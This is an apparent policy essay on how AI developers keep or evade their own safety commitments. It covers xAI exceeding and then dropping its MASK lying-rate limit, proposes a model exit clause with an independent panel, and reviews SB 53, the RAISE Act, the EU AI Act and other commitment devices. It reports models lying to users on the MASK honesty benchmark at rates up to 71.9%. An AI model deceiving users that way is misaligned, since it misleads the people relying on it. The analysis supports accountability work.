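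Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified the release by arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The card itself does not mention the limit. In it, xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". But xAI also acknowledged that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model, and xAI's framework had no exception for coding.

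The framework did contain a possible exit. xAI had written that for "a particular modality and/or type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. To use it, xAI would have had to argue that the coding model's benefits were large enough. Instead, xAI played down the result and did not acknowledge exceeding its limit.

| Model | Date of model card | Rate of lying on MASK |
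|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test |

Grok 4 Fast was a general-purpose model, so xAI could not make the same argument about the score it got with reasoning turned off. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), an instruction to be truthful lowered that score to 54%, still above the 50% limit. xAI left the instruction out of the version it deployed, although it said in its framework that it told its models not to deceive users. The scores in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) were just below the limit. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two, so a score of 49% may not mean that the true rate is below half.

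xAI kept the limit in December, when xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August document. By April it was using a "modified version" of MASK, which xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not explain. Then xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, dropped the number. The final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

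The broken limit may have mattered little for safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk and that a 50% limit would be far too high anyway. But a company that concludes it chose the wrong test can announce a better one before its next release. After August 2025, nobody could count on this limit to stop xAI from releasing a model.

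Gallagher describes two other disputes about what a rule covers. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. It argued that its safeguards against misaligned behavior were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure. The same month, Google upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, whose score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson said the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later added that the company had done more.

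### Choices for each element

In all these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant. Better drafting can remove much of that freedom.

| Element | Drafting choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event outsiders can observe, with the test, its version and the model's settings fixed in advance | Choosing whichever score passes |
| Decider | People who gain nothing if the company leaves | Judging one's own case |
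| Evidence | Full access for an outside reviewer | Claims about rivals that nobody can check |
| Procedure | A waiting period before the exit opens, and a cost for using it | A rushed release, and false claims that cost nothing |
| Replacement | The narrowest suspension that meets the problem, with an end date | A temporary exception that becomes permanent |
| Notice | Public reasons before the waiting period starts | Learning of the exit after the release |

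The hardest part of an exit clause to arrange is who decides whether the company may use it. Williams and Freund noted that a third party already checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its policy's main procedures. Anthropic thought broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organizations did such work. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organizations by committing to work with them.

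A panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose it has five members, each with an independent one-in-four chance of misjudging a case. If three votes are enough, the panel approves an unjustified exit about 10% of the time. A four-vote rule lowers that to about 2%, but it rejects 37% of justified exits instead of 10%. When a wrong exit could contribute to a catastrophe, the four-vote rule is probably worth the extra refusals. Real panelists hear the same evidence and may make the same mistakes, so the protection is weaker than calculated here.

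If a suspension has an end date, the company has to prove its case again to extend it, so a busy or divided panel can't leave the suspension in place by doing nothing.

### A model clause

This clause is for a company that promises not to release a model without stated safeguards:

> The company will not release a model, or let an affiliate or a buyer of the model release it, until the model has the safeguards in Schedule A and passes the tests in Schedule B. The company may suspend one safeguard on one model only if an unaffiliated developer has released a model that crosses the danger threshold in Schedule B without that safeguard (the "release condition"). The company must first publish its request and reasons, and give the review panel all its evidence. The safeguard stays unless four of the panel's five members, none of whom may have a financial interest in an AI developer, find that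 the release condition holds and that the suspension would not materially increase the risk to the public. The panel must publish its findings, and the suspension begins 30 days later. During the suspension, the company must keep its protections stronger than the other developer's, must not publish the model's weights, and must pay half its revenue from the model into a public safety fund that cannot benefit the company or its investors. The suspension ends after 90 days, or as soon as the release condition no longer holds, unless the panel renews it by the same procedure. Lack of money, new owners and new managers do not suspend this promise. The nonprofit that appoints the panel is a party to this agreement, may ask a court to enforce it, and must consent to any change.

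The ban on publishing weights exists because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded. The payment works like the earlier exit fee, but it is a share of revenue so that the company can pay it from what it earns by leaving.

### Three events

Suppose a rival releases a dangerous model on March 1 without a filter that the company is still building. The company publishes its request on March 8, the panel approves it on April 5, and the suspension begins on May 5. The company has lost about two months, and it must withdraw its own model on August 3 unless it has finished the filter or won a renewal. If the model earns $600 million during the suspension and costs $200 million to run, the company gives up $300 million of its $400 million profit and keeps $100 million. If the model cost more than $300 million to run, the company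 would lose money and would do better to finish the filter.

The panel could also refuse. If the company's model were much more capable than the rival's, releasing it without the filter could add a lot of risk even though the first condition held.

A company in a cash crisis may have enough money for three months when its safeguards will take five. The clause offers no exit, so the company has to raise money, cut costs or sell other products. It might also go bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a failing company reject many of its continuing contracts, leaving the other party with a claim for damages, and a court may let a buyer take the model free of the old promise. The best protection is for the company to set aside enough money, while it is still rich, to pay for a delay of several months.

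In a change of control, a buyer might acquire every share and replace the board. The new owner could then rewrite a policy or a certificate on its own, but changing the contract would require the nonprofit's consent. The nonprofit could also sue in its own name, which the Ben & Jerry's directors mostly could not. The buyer would not appoint the panel or write its eligibility rules, so it could not remove members by imposing term limits like Magnum's.

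### How a company could still abuse it

A company could get around the word "release" by using an unsafe model internally or offering it to thousands of customers as a private preview. The schedules would have to define both kinds of use, but a definition that covers every internal experiment would be unworkable.

A large developer could also create the trigger itself by funding a careless start-up and then citing the start-up's model as grounds for exit. The word "unaffiliated" prevents this only if the contract sets a low limit on shared ownership. For example, if Google signed the clause with a 10% limit, it could not cite a model from Anthropic, in which it holds a 13.4% stake.

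A company could request one suspension after another. Each might be reasonable, but several together could leave a model with few safeguards, so the panel should assess their combined effect.

The nonprofit is the greatest weakness. If the company funds it every year, the company can apply the same pressure that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation faced. An endowment at the start would reduce that pressure, but the founders still choose the first trustees. If the nonprofit accepts money in exchange for consenting to a change, the public loses the promise. The nonprofit's charter should forbid such payments so that a state attorney general can object if the trustees accept one.

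### What the law can punish

Few companies will sign such a contract voluntarily. Most safety promises are in published policies, which several laws now cover.

| Law | Duty when a policy changes | Conduct it can punish | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Breaking the company's own framework, or making false or misleading statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
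| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish the new text and a justification | Similar to California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that signed the code send regulators the new text and explain the changes | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
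| US consumer-protection law | None specific to AI safety | Deceiving customers | Mostly court or agency orders, and sometimes refunds or fines |
| US securities law | None specific to AI safety | Misleading investors | Fines and compensation for investors' losses |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the most direct. It requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. xAI released its coding model a month before the governor signed the law. If a covered company released a covered model the same way today, only California's attorney general could sue, although the law also protects safety staff who report violations.

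SB 53 does not stop a company from removing a limit and then exceeding it. The company has 30 days after the change to publish it and give reasons, so the law does not require advance notice. xAI's June framework does not explain why the company dropped its numerical limit, though the law would let xAI publish its reasons separately.

The maximum penalty is also small. It is $1 million, or about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also dropped a plan for annual outside audits from 2030, which appears in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft. Still, an investigation can cost a company more than the fine. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports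 that Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and that his office is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

New York has followed much the same model. The law firm Davis Polk describes the same duties to comply with a published framework and to justify material changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers also cut the penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The amendment became law in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks.

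These state laws make a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because a regulator can prove that a company exceeded 50% much more easily than it can prove poor "overall judgment". Gallagher found that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53 was much thinner than its voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. She argued that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the document is so easy to comply with. She would prefer standards set by an independent expert body under government supervision, as in accounting. She also cites Dean Ball's reply that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards now.

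Only the EU's AI Act might stop a company from openly weakening its safeguards. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the code. A company that rewrote its policy would still have that duty, and the European Commission could fine it or restrict its model. To do so, the Commission would have to show that the remaining safeguards were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a company broke its own rule.

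Consumer-protection law can sometimes limit a change of policy. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal data, rented it out anyway, and then rewritten its privacy policy. The commission objected to the broken promise and to applying the new policy to data that customers had provided under the old one. A customer who had paid in advance for an AI service with certain safeguards might have a similar complaint if the vendor dropped them, but someone who never bought the service would not.

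Under securities law, a listed company takes a serious risk if it claims to follow its safety policy while secretly ignoring it, but a company that announces a weaker policy is telling the truth. Investors must also have lost money to recover damages, and dropping an expensive safeguard may raise the share price.

The state laws may not last. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

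### Costlier devices

The law mostly lets companies weaken their promises openly, so a company that wants people to believe its promise has to give someone else power over it or put money at risk.

A company could give an outsider a share with a veto over changes to its mission. Reuters did this when it listed in 1984. A company run by independent trustees received a single Founders Share, which could outvote all the others to protect the news agency's principles of independence. Reuters also barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more, but the trustees waived that limit so that Thomson could buy Reuters in 2008. The deal gave the Thomson family's holding company about 53% of the combined business. The waiver was not necessarily a failure, since the trustees judged that the principles would be safe and kept the Founders Share, but it shows that a veto depends on its holder's judgment.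 A veto also works better against changes to a document than against a decision to release a model, because a release needs no amendment.

Companies already forfeit money for missing public goals. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed a climate target, and it missed its 2023 emissions target. The increase costs €2.5 million a year for every €1 billion borrowed, which a large company can easily afford. The main objection is that the money goes to bondholders, who gain when the company misses its target. A safety forfeit should go to a fund that has no influence over the company, and the amount has to be large enough to matter without bankrupting the company.

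Customers can obtain contract rights more easily than the public can. The software company Salesforce, for example, promises business customers not to materially reduce the overall security of its services during a subscription. An AI developer could promise the same about its safeguards and let customers cancel and get a refund if it broke that promise. This would work well against failures that hurt customers, such as a leak of their data, but would do little to stop someone else from building a weapon with the model. Customers who want a more capable product may also gladly waive the safeguard.

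Staff have more reason to care about the mission, so a company could let them leave with all their promised shares if it suspends a safeguard. But employees close to a large payout might then welcome a suspension. By contrast, OpenAI used its exit papers until 2024 to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company.

A company could also make a strong promise that takes effect only when its rivals join. The Paris climate agreement had to be ratified by 55 countries with at least 55% of global emissions, and it came into force less than a year after negotiators adopted it. The treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list, and it is still not in force after 30 years. A safety agreement should therefore be able to take effect without every developer. If five developers are each independently 80% likely to join, requiring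 four instead of all five raises the chance that the agreement takes effect from 33% to 74%.

The objection is that the fifth developer may be the most dangerous, and it gains customers while the others hold back. The agreement could also raise the same antitrust problem as OpenAI's Charter promise. Developers that join may still not comply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 20 companies eventually agreed to the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which included publishing a safety policy. Only 12 had published one by December 2025.
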